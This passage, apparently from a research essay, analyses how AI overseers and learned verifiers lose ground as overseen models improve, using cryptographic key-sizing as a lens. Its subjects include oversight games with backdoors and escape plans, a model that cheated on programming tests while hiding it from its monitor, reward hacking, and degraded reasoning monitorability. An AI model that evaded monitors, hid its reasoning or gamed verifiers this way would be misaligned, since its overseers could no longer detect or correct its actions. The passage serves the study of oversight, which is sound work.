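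In general, with r_H for the overseen model's yearly gain on the task and r_G for the overseer's:

months until replacement = 12 × 287 / (r_H − r_G)

| Overseen model's gain per year | Overseer's gain per year | Months until success falls to 95% | Latest month to start on a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| 400 | 0 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 100 | 34.4 | 28.4 |
| 400 | 100 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
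| 200 | 200 | no limit | none |

Doubling the growth rate halves the overseer's lifetime but cuts the time before work on its replacement must start by three-quarters, because building the replacement still takes six months. If growth doubled again, to 800 points a year, the developer would have to start building the replacement before deploying the original.

The schedule has no margin for a wrong forecast. Suppose the developer plans for 200 points a year and the model gains 400. When work on the replacement begins in month 11, the overseer's success rate has already fallen to 92%. By month 17, when the replacement arrives, the rate is 78%, and the overseer misses more than four times as many bad outputs as the developer was willing to accept.

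An error in the starting figure matters about as much. An overseer whose lead is 100 points smaller than estimated succeeds 98.2% of the time instead of 99%, and distinguishing those two rates takes a few thousand test cases. Planning for the smaller lead moves the replacement date up to month 11 and the start of work to month 5.

The overseer can safely lose about 2.4 bits, and it loses 1.7 bits a year. Cryptographers usually assume that faster hardware reduces a cipher's security by two-thirds of a bit a year, and they allow for decades of that loss. To be safe, an overseer would need either a far larger lead or frequent replacement.

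Even 99% may be too low a target, because it applies to a single attempt. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) considers a monitor that covers 99% of the ways an AI agent can affect the world. Over 100 independent actions, the chance that at least one falls outside the monitor's coverage is 63%. To keep the chance of any miss in 100 attempts to about 1%, an overseer would need a 99.99% chance of catching each one, which takes a lead of 1,600 points. The comparison with cryptography is somewhat unfair to overseers, because a defender learns nothing from a wrong guess at a key, whereas an overseer that catches the first bad output gives the developer a reason to shut the model down. How much a developer needs the 99.99% rate therefore depends on what happens after the first alarm.

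### What it takes for the overseer to keep up

The last row of the schedule, where the overseer improves as fast as the overseen model, is the most favourable, but that improvement takes resources. An overseer can gain points without a better model by running the same model more often and keeping the best attempt. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares AI agents with this method, independent sampling, which gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, making up 200 points a year would require multiplying computing by about 3.2 each year, or by 32 over three years. It would also require a way to recognise the overseer's best attempt. The overseen model can use the same method, and would gain 400 points from ten attempts at a backdoor if it could pick out the best one.

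Research might produce better overseers more cheaply, but its returns can diminish. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models a race in which AI systems divide their labour between making AI more capable and improving oversight. In one example, a growing share of the labour goes to oversight, which prevents runaway growth in capability. Oversight still falls behind, because each advance makes the next one harder to find. The example rests on assumed rates of return. Besides tracking funding for oversight research, the paper recommends measuring how much the research gains from extra labour and how quickly it gets harder. A developer who assumes the overseer will gain a steady 100 or 200 points a year is guessing at both of these rates.

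### How far the curve can support a schedule

Engels and colleagues tested models across a range of 274 Arena points, so the success rates at a gap of 400 depend on extending the lines beyond the tested range, and those at 1,000 depend on it much more. Engels and colleagues assumed that neither side would plateau. The real success rates would be lower if only the overseer plateaued and higher if only the overseen model did. The strongest model in the study is several generations behind those of late 2026.

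The upper end of the success range is uncertain for another reason. An overseer with a true success rate of 99% has a 61% chance of winning all 50 games in a sample, so 50 games can't reliably distinguish it from one that succeeds 99.9% of the time. Those two rates are 400 Elo points apart, or two years of growth in the illustration. Pooling results across many pairings helps, but only if the Elo formula holds at the extremes. Confirming 99% directly would take about 300 games without a loss. The formula also gives each model a single number for each role, so it can't represent a particular kind of bad output that one overseer always accepts.

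Chatbot Arena ratings are a doubtful measure of general ability because visitors to the site vote for whichever of two answers they prefer, so the ratings partly reflect how pleasing a model's answers are. Engels and colleagues suspect this is why some models didn't fit the curve in the counting game, but they still consider the ratings a reasonable overall measure of ability. A developer could fit the same kind of curve to a different measure, such as METR's time horizons, though the slopes would probably change.

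The games also differ from real oversight. The models played their roles because they were prompted to, and Engels and colleagues accept that this may understate what a model trained to deceive could do. The backdoors were short changes to single files and often obvious to human readers. Planning an escape in a story is much easier than carrying one out. In Wargames, the result depends on a narrator that is itself a language model with its own quirks. A scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, apparently a character from a chatbot site, appeared in 12% of the transcripts. The narrator may also be unable to tell a brilliant plan from a fairly good one, which would make the escapees' slope look flatter than it is.

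For these reasons, the four percentages are weak evidence about any deployed overseer. The method is more useful, because a developer could have several generations of models attack the actual overseer, fit a line to the results, and check whether the line predicts the next generation's results. Engels and colleagues likewise call for measuring slopes on the oversight methods that developers plan to use.

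### Rival measurements from 2026

The approach assumes that an overseer's performance depends mainly on its general ability. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, found a case where general ability may hardly matter. Nine models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, read conversations in which an assistant told a customer a personal detail. The models had to decide whether the detail belonged to another customer.

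Xu controlled how much evidence the conversation contained. In some cases the leaked detail looked exactly like a correct one, so no reader of the conversation, however capable, could have done better than chance, and all nine models scored about 50%. In others the leak was obvious, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of these, but the models averaged only 60.9%. Their scores showed no clear relation to their general ability (rank correlation 0.15), though only a strong relation would have been detectable with nine models.

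Adding one instruction, to check whether the value was of the right kind, raised the average score from 58.9% to 83.8%. If we treat these scores as success rates, the gain is about 220 Elo points, more than a year of growth in the illustrative schedule. The instruction made no difference when the conversation lacked the necessary evidence. In those cases, running the request a second time with the other customers' data changed, and giving the models a rule for comparing the two answers, raised their score to 90%. Models that had to imagine the second run stayed at chance.

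These results do not directly contradict the game results. Nobody was trying to evade Xu's monitors, so the experiment concerns only the overseer's slope, which Engels and colleagues also found to be nearly flat in Backdoor Code. But Xu's results affect how a developer should use the curve. A low success rate may come from poor instructions or missing information, and a developer who blamed the capability gap would pay for a stronger model without fixing the problem. The developer should therefore improve the instructions and information as far as possible before measuring the slope.

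Xu also gives a reason to be wary of using models as judges. Two leading models approved all 40 topics in an earlier version of the test. A simple statistical check then showed that the leaked value was usually the larger or later of the two values, and correcting this overturned three of the original findings. The same concern applies to Wargames, where every result relies on a model's verdict.

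Oversight also depends on somebody acting on the warning when a monitor catches a bad output. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), one model sold a used car to another, with instructions to hide a failing transmission. A very small third model read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer of any deception. Each combination of models negotiated 100 times. The warnings made buyers walk away more often, but weaker buyers often accepted a bad deal even after a warning. A success rate that counted only the warnings would have missed those failures. To size a monitor that reports to a person or a weaker model, a developer would have to measure how often oversight prevents the bad outcome.

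## What happens to learned verifiers when the model they check improves

In the oversight games, the overseen models had instructions to deceive. A learned verifier can also get worse when the model it checks is trying to answer correctly, because a more capable model's mistakes are harder to notice.

### Better models make less visible mistakes

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each of the 15 models answered questions from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged answers from all 15. Verifiers saw the question and the full solution but not the correct answer. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues compared miss rates only on questions that every model had got wrong at least once.

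The verifier Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. On the Elo scale used for the oversight games, the unchanged verifier lost about 400 points relative to the model it checked. The two Qwen models come from the same company, so shared weaknesses may explain part of the drop. But in all three subjects, nearly all the verifiers did worse against stronger models.

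Verifiers accepted correct answers slightly more often as the models improved. Most verifiers accepted more than 70% of correct answers from every model, and nearly all of those from the strongest models. A verifier checking a strong model therefore accepts almost everything, so its acceptance is weak evidence that an answer is right. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, an acceptance would raise the odds that an answer is right by a factor of only 1.2. For Llama-3.1-8B, the factor could be as high as 3.1.

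Zhou and colleagues looked for the reason in the solutions. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other errors that are easy to spot, while strong models make fewer such errors. When a strong model overlooks a case early on, the rest of its solution follows consistently from the mistake and looks like a good proof.

A stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, which can offset the higher miss rate. Suppose a weak model gets half its answers wrong and the verifier misses 32% of those. Then 16% of all answers are wrong and accepted. If a stronger model gets 15% wrong and the verifier misses 83% of those, the figure is about 12%, so users are slightly better off. But developers can't count on this offset for sabotage, because a model that inserts faults on purpose need not insert fewer as it becomes more capable.

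### When a stronger verifier adds little

Upgrading the verifier as well may help little on hard questions. Averaged over all questions, models that solve problems better also verify better, and the relationship is nearly linear. It holds best for questions of medium difficulty. On hard maths questions, the verifiers' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected) levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. On hard questions in the other two subjects, better models were hardly better verifiers.

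One reason is that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. When they rejected a correct answer to a hard question, their own solution contained a mistake 39% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also used verifiers as filters, discarding every answer the verifier rejected and measuring how much the share of correct answers rose. When strong models wrote the answers, the share rose by at most about 10 percentage points. GPT-4o did little better as a verifier than Qwen2.5-7B, so a developer would have gained little by paying for the larger model.

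Filtering worked much better on weaker models. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-27B led Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points before filtering and by 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. A developer who cannot improve the verifier can therefore sometimes use a weaker model, whose errors the verifier can catch, and lose little performance.

Human overseers face a similar problem. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested simple ways of helping people judge answers from a version of GPT-4 and found no overall advantage. In one experiment, people who researched an answer online became more confident in it even when it was wrong. The paper also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging study, whose participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

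### Optimising against a verifier

In the cases discussed so far, nobody used the verifier's judgments to choose or train the model it checks. When developers do, they also reinforce behavior that the verifier wrongly approves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far developers can optimize for a learned verifier's approval before the model's actual performance declines.

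Gao and colleagues studied reward models, which are learned verifiers that give each answer a score instead of a verdict. Developers normally train them on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and defined its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores highest.

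The true reward first rose with n and then fell, following the formula

R = d(a − bd)

where R is the gain in true reward over picking an answer at random. The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

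The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b). At twice that distance the whole gain is gone, and beyond it selection does harm. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 million | 3.6 | 1.02 |
| 1 billion | 4.4 | 0.50 |
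| 200 billion | 5.0 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where extra length improves them. They chose the formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

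The peak resembles a usage limit in cryptography. Encrypting more data with one key helps an attacker, so standards cap the amount. For a widely used mode of AES with random starting values, NIST allows at most 2^32 messages per key. The user then switches to a new key, which takes almost no effort. A developer could likewise stop optimising at d = a/(2b) and train a new verifier. But the old verifier's score keeps rising past the peak, so the developer needs an independent measure of quality to tell that the limit has passed.

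The limit also depends on how the developer optimises. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself by rewarding it for high-scoring answers, requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement. A limit measured with one method therefore doesn't carry over to the other. In cryptography, by contrast, an attack that takes 2^90 operations takes that many regardless of who runs it.

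For reinforcement learning, the formula becomes R = d(a − b ln d). Gao and colleagues used it to estimate the benefit of replacing the verifier during training. If a developer divides training into k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the true reward rises by b × d × ln k, assuming that a and b stay the same. Each doubling of the number of stages adds about 0.69bd, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many additional reward models as the last.

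The effect of a better overseen model on this limit is less clear. Gao and colleagues compared overseen models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both. This seems to conflict with the higher miss rates that Zhou and colleagues found for stronger models. However, the comparison covered only two model sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold for models that can.

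Later work has done more to extend the formulas than to test that warning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on human preferences, so the limit still applies when no separate reward model acts as the verifier.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the limit depends on the amount of training data. In their mathematical model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

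√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the verifier's training data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K passes about log M, further optimisation cannot help and may do harm.

Adding comparisons is much less effective than lengthening a key. In best-of-n selection, K is roughly ln n − 1, so the useful number of answers grows at most in proportion to M. To choose safely among ten times as many answers, a developer needs at least ten times as many comparisons, and perhaps a hundred times as many, because the gain that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable grows more slowly than their upper bound. Adding four bits to a cipher's key makes an attacker's search more than ten times as long.

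Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The highest true reward grew with the data almost exactly as predicted, although for the smallest verifiers a plain logarithm fitted about as well. They measured the peak's height, so the advice on where to stop still rests mainly on theory. They also used the same overseen model throughout, so they did not test whether a stronger one would reach the limit sooner.

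### Whether stacking verifiers works like adding rounds

A cipher designer can add rounds to increase the security margin. An AI developer might similarly require every output to pass several verifiers. If each verifier misses 10% of bad outputs and their misses are independent, two together miss 1% and four miss 0.01%.

The analogy between stacked verifiers and cipher rounds is flawed. Each round of a cipher works on the previous round's output, so an attacker has to undo the rounds in combination. Stacked verifiers all check the same output, and a fault that none of them detects passes them all.

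*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) shows that giving more weight to more reliable verifiers can work much better than averaging scores. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each question from four benchmarks, and 33 verifiers of similar size or smaller scored them. Taking the first answer gave 68.4% correct, and averaging the scores of ten highly ranked reward models raised this only to 69.1%. Weaver, the paper's weighting method, reached 87.7%, while a perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%.

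Weaver estimates each verifier's reliability mostly from how often it agrees with the others, so it needs very few answers of known quality. The calculation assumes that verifiers err independently given an answer's true quality, but in practice they don't. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues added verifiers one at a time, up to 15, each contributed less than the last, which they attribute to "correlated biases on hard examples". The method also selects the best of 100 answers, an easier task than deciding whether a single output is safe.

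Shared errors may become more common as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. The correction for chance matters because accurate models agree most of the time anyway. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. In its simplest form, the measure is

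(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, the overlap is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Independent models score 0. The full version also depends on which wrong answer each model gave and how confident it was.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, comparing models of similar accuracy from different developers. The more capable the models, the more their mistakes overlapped. Verifiers also gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Across nine verifiers, the correlation between similarity and the verifier's marks averaged 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this correlation, since accurate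 models resemble one another, but a weaker correlation remained for every verifier after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

These results come from multiple-choice tests of models available by early 2025, and they don't establish why the errors converge. They are still a reason to doubt that verifiers from different companies fail independently.

Even a small amount of overlap limits what stacking can achieve. In an invented example, each verifier misses 10% of bad outputs, and a fifth of those misses have a cause that all the verifiers share. The shared cause lets 2% of bad outputs past every verifier. To reach 10% in total, each verifier must miss a further 8.2% of the remaining outputs, and these misses are independent. With k verifiers, the combined miss rate is

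0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082^k

| Verifiers | Miss rate if all misses are independent | Miss rate with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% |
| any larger number | approaches 0 | never below 2% |

A second verifier is well worth having, but a fourth catches almost no additional bad outputs and still raises false alarms. If each verifier independently rejects 5% of good outputs, four together reject about 19%.

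Developers can measure how often verifiers miss the same bad outputs before relying on a stack of them. Among 1,000 planted bad outputs, two independent verifiers would both miss about 10, while the pair in the example would both miss about 27. The difference is clearer with three verifiers, which would all miss about 1 if they were independent and about 21 in the example. The test has to use outputs from the model that the stack will oversee, because a new model may make more of the mistakes that all the verifiers miss.

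If the overlap is large, the developer needs a different kind of check, such as the second run with another customer's data in Xu's experiment.

### Whether written reasoning stays readable

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning has evidence missing from the final answer. Its margin depends on the model's monitorability, which is how reliably a reader can tell from the reasoning what the model is doing. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) proposes ways to measure this. In one kind of test, experimenters add a hint to a question and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint influenced the answer.

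Guan's team and others found that monitorability often improves early in reinforcement learning, without anyone aiming for it, and then levels off or declines, according to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026). Xiong's team studied this pattern in two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. Their score multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears, so a perfect monitor scores 1.

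| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Everything except instruction-following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Instruction-following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Programming | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |

The table averages both models, which hides some losses. Training the larger model on science made its reasoning on programming questions much harder to monitor. The correlation between monitorability and capability was positive for some subjects and negative for others, and the signs differed between the models, so a developer cannot project monitorability from a forecast of capability.

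Some ordinary training goals clearly make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly, which makes it cheaper to run. Another model rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was, on a scale from 0 to 4. On a set of hard science questions, the rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 in 200 training steps. Anwar and colleagues then rewarded the model when its output was easier to predict from its reasoning, and recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the savings in length.

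Training against the monitor itself did far more damage. In a second experiment, Anwar and colleagues took a smaller model that had learned to cheat on programming tests while hiding this from a monitor, which caught only 1.4% of the cheating. This damage is closer to a structural break than to gradual wear, because the monitor became nearly useless without any change to the monitor or to the size of the model it oversaw. After their repair training, the monitor caught 37% of the cheating, with few false alarms, but still missed most of it.

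*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies another cause, rewards that don't match what the developer wanted. It also lists causes that other researchers fear, including graders that accidentally see the reasoning and models that reason without writing anything down.

These results are hard to compare because the measurements are uncertain. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, point out that a model may give the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint. Suppose it gives that answer 20% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it. The hint then influenced at least 60% of the hinted answers, since 30 of the 50 percentage points are new. Suppose it influenced exactly 60 of every 100 hinted answers, and the monitor flags 60 of the 100. The monitor may have caught all 60 that the hint influenced, or it may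 have flagged the other 40 and caught only 20 of those 60. The true detection rate is therefore between 33% and 100%.

The measure from Guan's team gives the upper end of this range. Fu and colleagues tried three ways of training models to be easier to monitor, and all three generally raised the scores based on both ends. On one task, however, the upper-end score rose by 12 points while the lower-end score fell by 6. A developer who watched only the upper-end score would have concluded that the model had become easier to monitor, when it may have become harder.

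None of these experiments compares models that differ only in size, so they don't isolate the effect of scale. They show that monitorability depends heavily on how developers train a model, and that it can change within a few hundred training steps. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning therefore needs retesting after each change to the training, even if the model's general ability has stayed the same.

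### A guarantee that adjusts to the model

A developer can adjust how cautiously the system acts on a verifier's judgments instead of forecasting how the verifier will perform. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) does this with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of harm.

An AI agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One option is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers score every action too, and the penalty for an action is the total amount by which their scores differ from the ones they gave the fallback. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

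usefulness − λ × penalty

where λ sets the level of caution. After each action the system learns whether harm occurred, recorded as a loss between 0 and 1, and updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the developer will tolerate and η is the step size. With α = 5% and η = 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so λ has no net change when one action in twenty is harmful.

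The guarantee follows from this bookkeeping. Above some threshold L, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness, so the system always picks the fallback, no harm occurs and λ falls again. λ can therefore never exceed L by more than one step. If harm occurred much more often than α, λ would have to rise past that ceiling. With λ starting at λ₀, the average loss over T actions is at most

α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

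With L = 1, λ₀ = 0 and the values above, the bound is 16% after 100 actions, 6.1% after 1,000 and 5.1% after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chooses.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, with different amounts of effort. On about half the problems, it was told to hide a security flaw in the most thorough solution. The least thorough solution served as the fallback. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, reviewed each solution in ten calls.

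For comparison, the last column of the table gives the share of problems that a developer would expect to solve without overseers, at the same rate of flaws, by using a weighted coin toss to choose between the fallback and the most thorough solution.

| Target α | Flawed solutions chosen | Problems solved | Solved by weighted coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
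| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| no oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the rate of flaws close to each target, as promised, but a guarantee on harm doesn't ensure that the system remains useful. The method solved at most about one percentage point more problems than the coin would have, or three or four problems out of 300. The overseers contributed little in this experiment, and most of the safety came from choosing worse solutions.

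It also covers only an average. A target of 5% permits 50 harmful actions in 1,000, and Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

The guarantee can survive a change of overseen model if its assumptions still hold: the fallback is harmless, the overseers score every other action differently from the fallback, and the system learns about each loss. In the test closest to such a change, the share of problems with a planted flaw jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, and the rate of flawed choices stayed within about two points of the target.

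A more capable model puts the second assumption at risk. Overman and Bayati show that the threshold L is at most B/κ, where B is the largest advantage in usefulness that any action has over the fallback and κ is the smallest penalty that any harmful action receives. Suppose a new model's harmful actions look ten times more like the fallback to the overseers, so that κ falls from 1 to 0.1 while B stays at 1. L can then rise from 1 to 10, which would raise the bound after 1,000 actions from 6.1% to 15.1%. The long-run target is still 5%, but the system may take ten times as long to approach it. If the overseers score some harmful action the same as the fallback, κ is zero, no level of caution rules that action out, and the guarantee fails. The developer also has to cap the usefulness scores, because otherwise the model could report a score high enough to outweigh any penalty.

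The third assumption is the hardest to meet. In the programming test, the experimenters knew about every flaw because they had requested it, but in real use someone has to discover the harm. The guarantee holds despite delays and random errors that cancel out, but a flaw that nobody finds counts as a success and lowers λ. If a fixed share m of losses goes unnoticed, the method holds the observed rate at α, while the true rate can be α/(1 − m). Suppose a developer relied on a learned verifier that missed 83% of losses, as Qwen2.5-72B did with wrong answers from the stronger model. A target of 5% would then permit a true rate of about 29%.

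## Which premises of cryptographic sizing hold for AI oversight

Ciphers also lose strength as attackers improve, so the decline of learned verifiers does not by itself rule out sizing them. Cryptographers cope with the decline by adding margin. The case for doing the same with AI overseers depends on five premises:

1. A little extra effort by the defender costs the attacker far more.
2. Public attacks on a scheme give a usable estimate of its strength.
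3. The attacker's growth does not depend on the defence.
4. The defender can turn up the scheme's strength, as with key length, without redesigning it.
5. A replacement of a different kind is ready if the scheme fails.

If all five premises hold, a developer can forecast how capable the overseen model will become, add enough margin to cover the forecast, and switch overseers on time. Not every cryptographic scheme satisfies them (longer keys would not have protected SIKE, for example), but AES comes close.

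### Premise 1: extra effort costs the attacker more

Schneier, in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, explains that the mathematics of cryptography favours the defender because each extra key bit adds slightly to the defender's work but doubles the attacker's. AES encryption takes 14 rounds with a 256-bit key and 10 with a 128-bit key, so the longer key gives the user 40% more work but makes an exhaustive search 2^128 times longer. Schneier sees no such imbalance in computer security, where people and faulty software matter more than mathematics. Attackers and defenders there respond to each other, and the balance "can tip from defender to attacker overnight".

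AI oversight looks more like computer security than cryptography. An overseer can improve its odds by using more computing, but the model it oversees can improve its own odds just as much with the same amount of extra computing. Developers would also like a monitor to cost much less to run than the model it watches. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a safety filter with less computing than the model it guards will always have holes, as Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) summarises the result.

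Repeated checks support the premise when their misses are independent. Suppose an overseer catches a certain fault in half of its readings. Twenty independent readings would miss the fault about once in a million times, and each further reading would halve the miss rate, just as each added key bit halves the attacker's chance. But an overseer that doesn't understand the fault will probably still miss it on the twentieth reading. Repetition therefore helps against careless misses but does little about blind spots, which a model trying to evade the overseer would look for. In the earlier example of stacked verifiers, shared misses let through 2% of bad outputs however many verifiers the developer added, which caps the protection at less than 6 bits.

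In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the institute, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Every cipher can also be opened with the right key, so its strength depends on how much work it takes to find that key. Vassilev draws a similar conclusion for AI, that defenders should try to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. His proof doesn't provide an estimate of that cost. He also expects defenders to keep spending on finding and patching weaknesses, whereas an AES user can choose a longer key once.

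### Premise 2: public attacks measure strength

Cryptographers mostly lack proofs of strength too. FAI's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* notes that it is still an open mathematical problem whether public-key encryption is fundamentally secure. Confidence in a cipher comes from years of attacks on a fixed, published algorithm by people who agree on what counts as a successful attack.

Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI models and defences against them, has a much weaker record. Nicholas Carlini, who helped check the 2026 attack on AES, has broken more than 30 published defences. *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2021) uses a comparison by David Evans to show how far the field's standards are from cryptography's.

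| Field | Attacker's chance of success that defenders aim for | Chance at which experts consider the defence broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^−128 | 2^−127 |
| Computer systems | 2^−32 | 2^−20 |
| Machine learning | 2^−1 | 2^0 |

Machine learning researchers count a defence as a success if it stops half the attacks, and as broken only if every attack works. Carlini compared the field to cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical theory in the 1940s.

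Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with changes too small for people to notice. Defences against these attacks should be easy to test, because the method that trains the classifier, following the gradient of its error, also finds attacks when applied to the image. Carlini said in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that he could evaluate a new image defence in two days. Even so, researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years, and the best defences had barely improved since 2020.

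Peer review did not reliably catch the failures. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) examined a paper accepted by a leading security conference. The paper reported more than 60% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits when an attacker could change every pixel by up to half the range from black to white. Such an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than 10% on the ten digits. Carlini changed one line of the test code and accuracy fell to zero. The authors then changed the defence twice, and each time he again needed to change only one line.

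Language models are harder to evaluate. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the reasons. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, and an attacker can type anything. Automated searches work poorly on text, so people still find many of the best attacks by hand. Researchers often let another language model judge whether an attack succeeded. A defensive filter that resembles the judge can score almost perfectly while missing whatever the judge misses. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a later team may be testing a different system. Carlini said in his talk that he didn't think anyone knew how to check a defence for a language model.

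Rando and colleagues accept that typical attacks may work less often on newer models than on older ones, but they see little improvement against the worst attacks. A security margin has to cover the worst attack, so fewer failures on average don't show that the margin has grown.

Developers can recreate some of the conditions that make cryptanalysis informative. They can freeze an overseer, give outside teams full access, and define a bad output as one that fails an automated test, as in the Backdoor Code game. Rando and colleagues likewise recommend narrow, formal problems for researchers who want to measure progress. The resulting estimates of strength would apply only to the kinds of fault the developers had defined.

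Publishing the overseer is riskier than publishing a cipher, whose secret is a key that each user chooses and can replace. A learned verifier has no key, so an attack that works on the published copy will usually work on the deployed one. Rando and colleagues warn that companies now keep their defences secret instead, which prevents outsiders from testing them thoroughly.

### Premise 3: the attacker's growth is independent of the defence

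Choosing a longer key doesn't increase an attacker's computing power. But AI developers often build the overseer and the model it oversees with the same methods, so an advance that strengthens one also strengthens the other.

Progress that both sides share can help the defender. Faster computers help code-breakers, but they also make long keys faster to use, and the defender gains more on balance because of the underlying mathematics. In oversight, the result depends on which side's skill rises faster with general ability, and the measured slopes differ from game to game. Schneier describes the same uncertainty in software security. He writes that AI is already superhuman at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits and will probably become as good at writing patches, but that it is unclear which side will win.

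General progress may also not fix the overseer's worst mistakes. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, noted that an attacker could often reduce image classifiers with superhuman accuracy to random guessing. They concluded that robustness is a separate measure from performance. A developer who replaces an overseer with a more accurate model therefore has to repeat the attack tests.

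Training against a learned verifier links the two sides even more closely, because the verifier's weaknesses then help determine how the attacker develops. Key-length formulas do not include this effect.

Cryptographers cannot limit how much computing power an intelligence agency buys, but AI developers have some control over the models they oversee. A developer can decide how large to make the overseen model, how much computing it may use on a task, and whether to release it before the overseer is ready. It can also keep one verifier out of training and use it only for tests. The developer therefore partly chooses the capability gap instead of having to forecast it. This control covers only the developer's own models, and competition may make it expensive to use.

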